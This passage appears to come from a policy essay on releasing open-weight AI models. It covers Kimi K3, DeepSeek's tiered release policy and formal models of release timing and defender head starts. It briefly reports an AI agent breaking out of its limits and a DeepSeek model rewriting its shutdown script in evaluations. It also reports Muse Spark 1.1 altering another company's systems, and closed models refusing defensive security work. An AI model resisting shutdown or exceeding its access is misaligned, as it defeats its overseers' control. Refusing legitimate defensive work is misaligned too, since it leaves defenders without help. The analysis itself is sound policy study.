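The benefit to Moonshot's standing with investors is much less certain. Popularity presumably helps a company that wants to sell shares, but investors could also worry that the company has given away its main product. The timing of the share offering doesn't show which effect was stronger. Chinese developers were trying several ways to turn adoption into income, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), which considered it uncertain whether any would work in the long run.

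### Twenty chips to hold the weights

K3 stores most of its weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. If all 2.8 trillion weights were stored that way, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would hold the weights.

The real file is somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured it at 1,560.94 gigabytes, which needs 20 chips. K3's number format, MXFP4, adds an eight-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 gigabytes. The remaining 70 gigabytes or so probably come from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision. Moonshot trained K3 for this format from the start of fine-tuning, so the four-bit file is the full-quality version.

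Twenty chips would leave almost no memory for the text K3 is working on. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* calculates that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is about 25 gigabytes too small to hold the weights alone, while one with eight newer B300s has about 743 gigabytes left over. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although vLLM's *Kimi K3* doesn't include H100s in its recommended hardware. A year of continuous use would cost about $560,000 at that price, or about $205,000 at the $0.73 per chip-hour estimated earlier for H100s resold in a fire sale. A university department couldn't justify spending $560,000 on one model, but several departments might share the cost at the lower price.

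These costs protect the public less than the size of the file suggests. A criminal group that needed K3 for a ten-hour job could rent the same 32 chips for $640. It would also need skilled people and a cloud company that asked few questions, but not its own data centre.

The software to run K3 was ready much sooner than it had been for Japan's Fifth Generation programs. K3's unusual design broke many assumptions in existing software, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and volunteers prepared for this before the weights came out, and two free systems could run the model on release day. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that engineers also adapted K3 to Chinese chips from Alibaba and Huawei.

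### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In the weeks before the release, OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about Chinese open models. They said Chinese companies were sending huge numbers of requests to American models and using the answers to train cheaper ones. Axios reported that officials were considering measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open models.

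On July 24, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington in a public letter not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to 王, they wanted to keep a dispute about copying from turning into restrictions on open models in general. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and the number of signatories later passed 230. Anthropic had not signed by July 27, the day K3's weights came out.

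Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that day that the company had never supported a total ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, action against large-scale copying, and limits on chip sales to China. He considered the strongest models different because developers could hardly preserve their safeguards after release. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the most capable open models.

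Supporters of open weights had a recent example of why security teams need them. Hugging Face was investigating an AI agent that had broken out of its limits, and some closed models refused to help because the work looked like hacking. So its staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and contained the intrusion. Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others cited the case when they founded an alliance for open AI security tools.

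GLM-5.2 helps attackers just as readily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. A closed developer could offer vetted defenders a version that refuses less, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

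Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier, which might raise prices, block a country or retire a model. Most K3 users still have to rent someone else's servers, but they can choose among several hosts and switch if one stops offering the model. Running it privately makes them more independent but costs much more. They still depend on the developer for information about the training data, which the weights don't reveal.

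Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out servers, so they benefit when more people run models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and Anthropic's programming tool alone was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February.

The hardest disagreement is about enforcement. The journalist Tony Peng argued that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people need a website to download a model and often a cloud company to run it, and governments can regulate both. The leak of LLaMA showed that a file can spread without a website hosting it. But MacCarthy's argument is stronger for K3, because a home computer can't run it and few people own 32 H100s. American rules still wouldn't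 reach foreign cloud companies, so MacCarthy wants the United States and China to cooperate on dangerous models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, who supports open weights, would let a government block a release only if publishing the model would clearly make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and blocking it would clearly reduce the danger substantially. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, but he expected that one eventually would.

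The answer to the first question depends heavily on which existing tools count. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, K3 scored 42, compared with 13 for the open model GLM-5.2 and 40 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was therefore a big improvement for someone limited to open models, but a small one for someone who could use Opus 4.8. Programming scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability, but the choice of which tools to compare would matter with any test.

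Closed models belong in the comparison only if people could use them for the harm in question. In Moonshot's programming test, which includes some security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one of 80 tasks and passed 13 to a fallback model, while OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards intercepted GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 tasks. Developers of closed models can also ban customers who keep trying. An open model is therefore more useful to an attacker than a closed model of equal ability, so a comparison with closed models will underestimate marginal risk.

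Comparing a release only with existing open models can also let risk grow in small steps. Suppose a regulator scores how much a model could help with a cyberattack, and allows any release that scores no more than five points above the strongest open model. If that model scores 40, four developers could in turn publish models that score 45, 50, 55 and 60. Each release would pass and permanently raise the baseline, because developers cannot recall published weights. The regulator might never have approved a single jump from 40 to 60.

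Withholding a model protects nobody if the model is no more useful to an attacker than what people already have. Developers can defend a release this way when an equally capable model is already public, but the argument doesn't justify any of the four releases in the example, because all of them were above the baseline.

Two models with equal test scores can also differ in who can use them. If someone published a model as capable as K3 that ran on one gaming chip, it would not raise the highest capability available to the public, but millions more people could run it. Even if people expect a competitor's model next year, nobody can use it yet, so withholding a similar one delays access. Formal models of the release decision can account for this delay.

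### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy for comparing each new model with its rivals. It promised to keep releasing open weights, but not for every model. DeepSeek assesses downloads and hosted access separately, so a model that qualifies for its website doesn't automatically qualify to have its weights released.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier in each area, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. It compares the model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

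| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with a "red line" for unacceptable risk, safeguards, tests without outside filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
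| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It has these options only before release, and afterward it can do little more than follow news and research about the model and read reports of problems.

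DeepSeek tests models without the filters that protect its website because people who download the weights don't get those filters. In a November evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script for shutting it down in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A model can drop to a lower tier without changing, because the closed and open models it is compared with keep improving. Suppose open models trail closed ones by about seven months in some risk area, roughly the average gap on Epoch AI's general scale. A model that matches the closed frontier would start in L3. The frontier would soon pass it, moving it to L2, and after about seven months the best open models would pass it too. DeepSeek could then publish it under the ordinary procedure.

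This is reasonable if the other developers' models are available and just as dangerous. DeepSeek has partly addressed the rising baseline by classifying any release that raises it as L2 or higher, which requires the red-line analysis. It also records cumulative risk alongside each release's marginal risk, and in the earlier example the cumulative figure would show the full rise from 40 to 60. But the policy binds only DeepSeek. If Moonshot publishes a more capable model, the baseline rises and more of DeepSeek's own models fall into L1.

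A funding collapse could also affect the upper comparison, though the open baseline would stay the same. If several closed developers shut down their best hosted models, the "leading closed models" would be weaker, and a new DeepSeek model might reach L3 sooner.

The stricter conditions may not often apply to DeepSeek for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's estimate that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. Its best models are therefore more likely to be in L2 than L3, unless one is unusually capable in a single risk area.

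Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies any of this. The red lines have no fixed numerical limits, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Yicai Global reports in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and that outside experts attend only when the company invites them. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

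Still, the policy is a clear improvement. When DeepSeek released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests before the release. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including DeepSeek. Each future model card will have to state which risks DeepSeek tested and why it decided to publish, so readers will at least notice if those statements are missing.

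### OpenAI's exception and its tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a narrower provision for competitors' releases. If another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the real-world danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

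DeepSeek compares itself with rivals before every release, whereas OpenAI reserved the comparison for exceptional cases and promised to announce them. Under both approaches, the company that wants to release the model makes the final judgement. OpenAI's rule could also lead developers to relax their standards in turn, each because another already had. The promise to stay more protective than the other company would slow this process but not stop it.

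Some rules for protecting unreleased weights depend on how capable open models are. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based on the European Union's code of practice, requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as an open model on the market, since there is little reason to steal a model worse than one that can be downloaded. As open models improve, fewer private models will need this protection.

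OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant problems and let the model search the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which it had to break into practice systems. They then compared the trained model with closed and open models.

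Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had placed below its "high" risk level in both areas. The model was slightly better than the best open models at some biology tasks but did not substantially raise the level of ability available to the public. The comparison with o3 was useful because it was based on OpenAI's own risk levels, which didn't depend on what competitors had released. DeepSeek's red lines could serve the same purpose if the company made them specific enough.

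Training methods invented since 2025 may get more capability out of the same weights. But open models have improved so much that somebody looking for a dangerous model in December 2026 would probably start with a more capable one. The risk from old releases is now less important, but only because newer releases have increased the total risk.

### Meta, Washington and Beijing

Meta, which did more than any other American company to popularise open language models, now decides for each leading model whether to publish the weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. A year later, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to developers only as a hosted model. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. The company still supports open weights in public, as it did by signing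 the July letter.

During a security test of Muse Spark 1.1, a contractor's mistake gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, weeks after the model had gone on sale. Because Meta had kept the weights, it could still have changed or withdrawn the model.

The American government has set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Little about it is public, but it apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies, and argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. If anything, a review before release would be more valuable for open models.

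China is moving towards stricter treatment of its strongest open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. But the government also has reasons to keep supporting open weights. Open models can run on servers in other countries, which makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and they give Chinese chipmakers something to design for.

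In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to AI models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. The controls would therefore not affect copies of K3 downloaded in July, but a successor might need a licence. Foreigners could still use restricted models through Chinese websites and apps, where the developer can cut off access.

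## When release is worth its irreversibility: formal models of the decision

A developer who is unsure whether a model's weights are safe to publish can wait and learn more, but can't take the weights back after publishing them. Economists put a value on this kind of waiting in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the development of wild land. An owner who leaves a valley alone can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this difference and makes building look better than it is. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) compares this work with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 theory of business investment, in which a firm faces the same kind of decision about when to spend money it can't get back.

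### What waiting is worth

Suppose publishing a model would benefit society by 10 this year and 10 next year. But there is a 20% chance that people will find a way to do serious harm with it, in which case next year's result is −60. By next year the developer will know which case it is in.

Releasing now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6. If the developer waits, nobody gains anything this year, but the model is published next year only if it has turned out to be harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both choices do more good than harm on average, but waiting is better by 2.

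With these payoffs, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of serious harm is above one in six (17%). But releasing now has a positive expected value until that chance reaches 29%. A developer who only asks whether a release would do more good than harm will therefore publish too early when the chance is between 17% and 29%.

The gain from waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, the same conditions the OECD gives. If the developer could recall the model, releasing it now would be better than waiting, because the developer would collect 10 this year and could stop next year if the news was bad, for a total of 18. Hosted access is close to a release that can be recalled. Even if hosting brought only half the benefit in the first year, hosting first and publishing later would be worth 5 + 8 = 13, more than either choice above. But the developer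 has to be willing to cancel publication, and a release date fixed in advance, as with Kimi K3, makes that harder.

The developer also has to learn enough from waiting. If a year of testing misses some dangerous models but never flags a safe one, waiting beats immediate release only when the tests catch more than five in six dangerous models. Testing during a short wait may also miss abilities that later methods bring out, as they did with Qwen2.5.

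Fisher argued that the environmental economists and Dixit and Pindyck were measuring the same quantity. Traeger (2014) showed in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two quantities differ. In the example, a developer who waited but learned nothing would not release next year, because a blind release would then have an expected value of −4, so waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting to 8, and this increase is the environmental economists' "quasi-option value". Dixit and Pindyck's value also subtracts the 6 that the developer gives up by not releasing now, which leaves 2. Whether to wait depends on Dixit and Pindyck's value, so showing that more testing would be informative is not enough to justify waiting.

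### When a rival will publish anyway

If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model today, society gets this year's benefit of 10 and runs next year's risk whatever the developer does. Releasing and waiting are then both worth 6, so waiting gains nothing. If there is a 60% chance that the rival publishes today, waiting is worth 6.8, and at 20% it is worth 7.6.

The rival's timing also matters. Suppose the rival will publish next year regardless of the evidence. If the developer waits, people lose this year's benefit and still face the danger, so waiting is worth −4. "Others will release it anyway" can therefore be a strong argument, but only with some evidence of how likely they are to release it and when.

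The expectation that a rival will publish can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both may publish and get a result worth 6, although both would have preferred to wait for 8.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who care only about the public good will publish too often if each can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step therefore goes ahead if even one member mistakenly estimates its value as positive. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much.

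In the mathematical version, each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a release has a true value of −1, a single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. Among *N* independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, or about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Members can share their evidence, although people often still disagree afterwards. Each member can also require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting, which needs no communication. If the true values of possible steps are centred on zero and spread about as widely as the errors in members' estimates, the best threshold is 0.54 for two members and 1 for four. The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group. With five members and a true value of −1, a majority vote would approve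 the harmful step about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that someone takes it when anyone can act alone.

American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. A national law can restrict releases within one country, but the most permissive country then determines what is released to the world. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of an American government report, acknowledges that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models didn't restrict them too.

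*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the serious objection that history doesn't obviously support the case against acting alone, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies were so deferential that a little more boldness helped. Neither point establishes how bold AI developers are today.

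Assuming independent errors probably overstates the curse for open models. Developers run many of the same tests and read the same papers, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and ten of them may behave more like three or four independent ones. A funding collapse would directly reduce the number of developers. If six of ten failed, the chance of a mistaken release in the simple model would fall from 82% to 50%.

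### Who gets a substitute, and how soon

The calculations so far have treated the public as a single group. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) begins by observing that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something as good elsewhere. If spies can steal or copy a model within months while hospitals have to wait for a product they can afford, withholding it mostly delays the hospitals.

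Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic adversaries, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and defenders, the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. A developer can choose among four policies: keep control of access, give the model to selected defenders and publish it later, publish it at once with default safeguards, or publish it at once with minimal restrictions.

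Under controlled access, each group finds an adequate substitute at some random time. Commey assumes a constant substitution rate, λ (lambda), so the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). λ is the sum of the rates for every route, including theft, copying a hosted model's answers, and a competitor's release. At the baseline values, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, who wait 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait 1.43 years.

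Publishing the model gives everyone access immediately. After *t* years, the expected gain in a group's capability from release is therefore the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by e^(−λ*t*). If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, the group that would have waited longer for access gains more. In Commey's example, that group is the adversaries, with λ at 0.2 for them and 1.5 for defenders. After one year, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get the capability, so they get nearly the full benefit in any case.

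Commey compares the policies by adding up each one's benefits over time, then subtracting its harm and a one-time penalty for irreversibility. At the baseline, this penalty is zero for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. Because the model discounts the future at 35% a year, a one-time penalty of 0.38 is equivalent to losing 0.13 every year forever.

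Commey's treatment of irreversibility is much cruder than Arrow and Fisher's from 1974. Arrow and Fisher's planner loses something by building because news arrives too late to act on. Commey's developer commits to a policy at the start and never responds to news, so the analyst has to put in the cost of irreversibility as a number. The model also discounts harm at 35% a year, so harm done ten years from now counts for only 3% of the same harm today, which is strange when the released file may still be around then. The one-time cost could make up for this, but nobody has measured it.

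### The speed at which release becomes better

In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey proves that there is at most one tipping point. Controlled access is better if adversaries find substitutes more slowly than this, and open release is better if they find them faster:

λ\* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and θ (theta) is the net loss from release if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, the tipping point is 0.525 a year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. The baseline rate of 0.95 is well above that, so release is the better choice.

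When θ is 1 or more, controlled access is better however fast the adversaries are. This happens if opportunistic misuse or the irreversibility cost is very large, since a clever adversary's access to a substitute reduces neither. When θ is zero or less, release is better even against adversaries who would never have found a substitute. So even if determined attackers will get the capability anyway, justifying a release also requires estimating what everyone else would do with the model.

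### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also let defenders use a model first, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get it. A head start helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of this is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

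At Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year. The chance that defenders are ready within a one-year window, and before adversaries have a substitute, is then 0.70. In an unfavourable case, where defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance falls to 0.11. A longer window would hardly raise it, because adversaries would usually have a substitute before defenders were ready.

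*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest in more detail. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. In each one-week round, each side has some probability of completing its next step.

By Landolt and colleagues' estimates, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, needs about seven weeks to prepare an exploit. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and users take another nine to install it everywhere. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, preparing the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the patch usually ships first. This comparison leaves out attackers who study a finished patch to find the flaw it repairs, but the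 full game includes them.

In the simulations, giving both sides a better model increased attacks without helping defenders much. Defenders were protected by having a better model than the attackers. For Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round. For each of four successive model releases, giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations.

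Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the probabilities behind them came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and the simulations varied those probabilities only as much as the experts disagreed. The head start also depends on an assumed cost of delay and drops from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw to repair instead of two.

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026, which gave selected partners early access. Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 weaknesses in the Firefox browser. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer publishes the model, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August without waiting for Anthropic, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong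 about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 the open model that reached Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability. If so, the head start lasted less than five months, somewhat short of the recommended 168 days. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking suggests it was still a little weaker than Mythos Preview.

People disagree about how much harm followed. In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A rush of newly disclosed weaknesses in widely used software came next, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it and expected an expensive period of repairs. Lambert also notes that an attack takes more than one discovered flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from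 the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

### How the four policies compare

Commey also compared all four policies in a version of the model where a large advantage for adversaries does disproportionate harm. The scores in the table have no natural unit, and only their order and the gaps between them matter. The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the inputs.

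| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best defender-first window at the baseline lasted 1.72 years, but Commey capped it at two years and advises against treating 1.72 as a recommendation. Safeguards help even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them. At the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective.

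Commey chose all of these inputs to illustrate the argument, and none was measured. The percentages are shares of the settings tested, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the range of values treated as plausible. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide.

Comparisons within the 2,048 settings are more useful. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of the settings where opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it is in the highest. That share changes less with the speed of adversary substitution, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. In this model, the number of ordinary people who would misuse an easily available tool matters more than what China or organised criminals could get anyway, which is often the focus of arguments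 about open weights.

### If the rivals run out of money

Commey doesn't consider a funding collapse, so the following is an extrapolation, and the lower rates are assumptions. Suppose the adversaries' rate of 0.95 is the sum of 0.75 from competitors' new models and 0.20 from theft and similar routes. If funding collapses and competitors stop releasing better models, the adversaries' rate falls to 0.20. The defenders' rate could fall too, since a defender such as a hospital depends almost entirely on what developers publish or sell. The table shows what a release would add after two years if the model were equally useful to both groups.

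| Group | Substitution rate per year | Chance of a substitute within two years | Addition from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, boom | 0.95 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Sophisticated adversaries, after a collapse | 0.20 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Defenders, boom | 0.70 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Defenders, if their rate halves | 0.35 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Defenders, if their rate falls to 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.82 |

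The same release adds more than four times as much to the adversaries' capability after a collapse as during the boom. Whether defenders gain even more depends on how badly the collapse hurts their own alternatives. Either way, the release's benefits and harms are both much larger after a collapse. If θ is 0.6, the adversaries' rate would also drop from above the tipping point of 0.525 to below it, and controlled access would become the better policy.

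A developer who publishes during the boom because rivals are about to do the same is relying on those rivals staying in business. If their money runs out a month later, they may never publish, but the developer's weights will still be in circulation. Say the release adds 0.15 to adversaries' capability if the boom continues and 0.67 if funding collapses right afterward. If the developer sees a 30% chance of collapse, the expected addition is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.31, twice what it would be if the boom were certain to continue.

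This applies only to models more dangerous than the ones people can already download, since those will remain available after a collapse too.

Defenders who got a head start would have more time after a collapse. With the adversaries' rate at 0.20, the chance that the defenders deploy within a one-year window rises from 0.70 in the boom to 0.86. But security teams would lose money and staff too, and if they worked at half the speed, the chance would fall to 0.66, slightly lower than in the boom.

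### Steady rates and all-or-nothing access

A constant substitution rate fits the evidence poorly, because open models have tended to follow closed ones after a fairly regular lag. If that lag were exactly seven months, defenders working at Commey's baseline speed would have a 77% chance of finishing in time. Under Commey's formula the chance is 63%, because some adversaries find a substitute in the first few weeks. The formula also implies that 15% of adversaries still have no substitute after two years, whereas with a regular lag they would all have one. Short head starts may therefore be more useful than the formula implies, and long head starts may be less useful.

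The groups' waiting times aren't independent either. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, state hackers, teenagers and hospital technicians could all download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes such common shocks. A funding collapse would be another common shock, since it could slow every group's search at once.

Access can also be partial. A small hospital may be allowed to download K3 but unable to run it. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use, and found that immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only when defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did. Cheap chips after a collapse would shorten the delay for both groups, but defenders would still need people who knew how to use the model.

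### A developer short of cash

Commey's ranking and the worked example both assume a planner who considers everyone's interests, but a developer has its own incentives. Commey notes that a company that earns money from hosted access may withhold a model even if its release would benefit the public. A company that gains users or weakens a competitor by publishing may release a model whose misuse will harm other people.

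Boyle and Guthrie (2003), in *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity*, show that a firm that might run short of funds later gains less from waiting and so invests too early. If the payoffs in the example belonged to the developer, and it had a 25% chance of failing before next year, waiting would be worth 0.75 × 8 = 6, the same as releasing now. With any higher chance of failure, it would release at once, even though the danger to the public hadn't changed.

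However, a firm in trouble doesn't always want to publish its weights. *Investment under Uncertainty with Financial Constraints* finds that firms short of cash prefer projects that pay early. Publishing weights may attract investors but rarely brings in cash directly, whereas Character.AI could still sell its private models when it went bankrupt. A desperate developer might therefore publish its weights to attract attention or keep them private to sell them.

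Both models of a defender-first release assume that the developer will keep to its schedule. A company with six months of money left can't credibly promise defenders a year of exclusive access. If it fails halfway through that year, whoever buys the weights may cut the defenders off or publish the model early.
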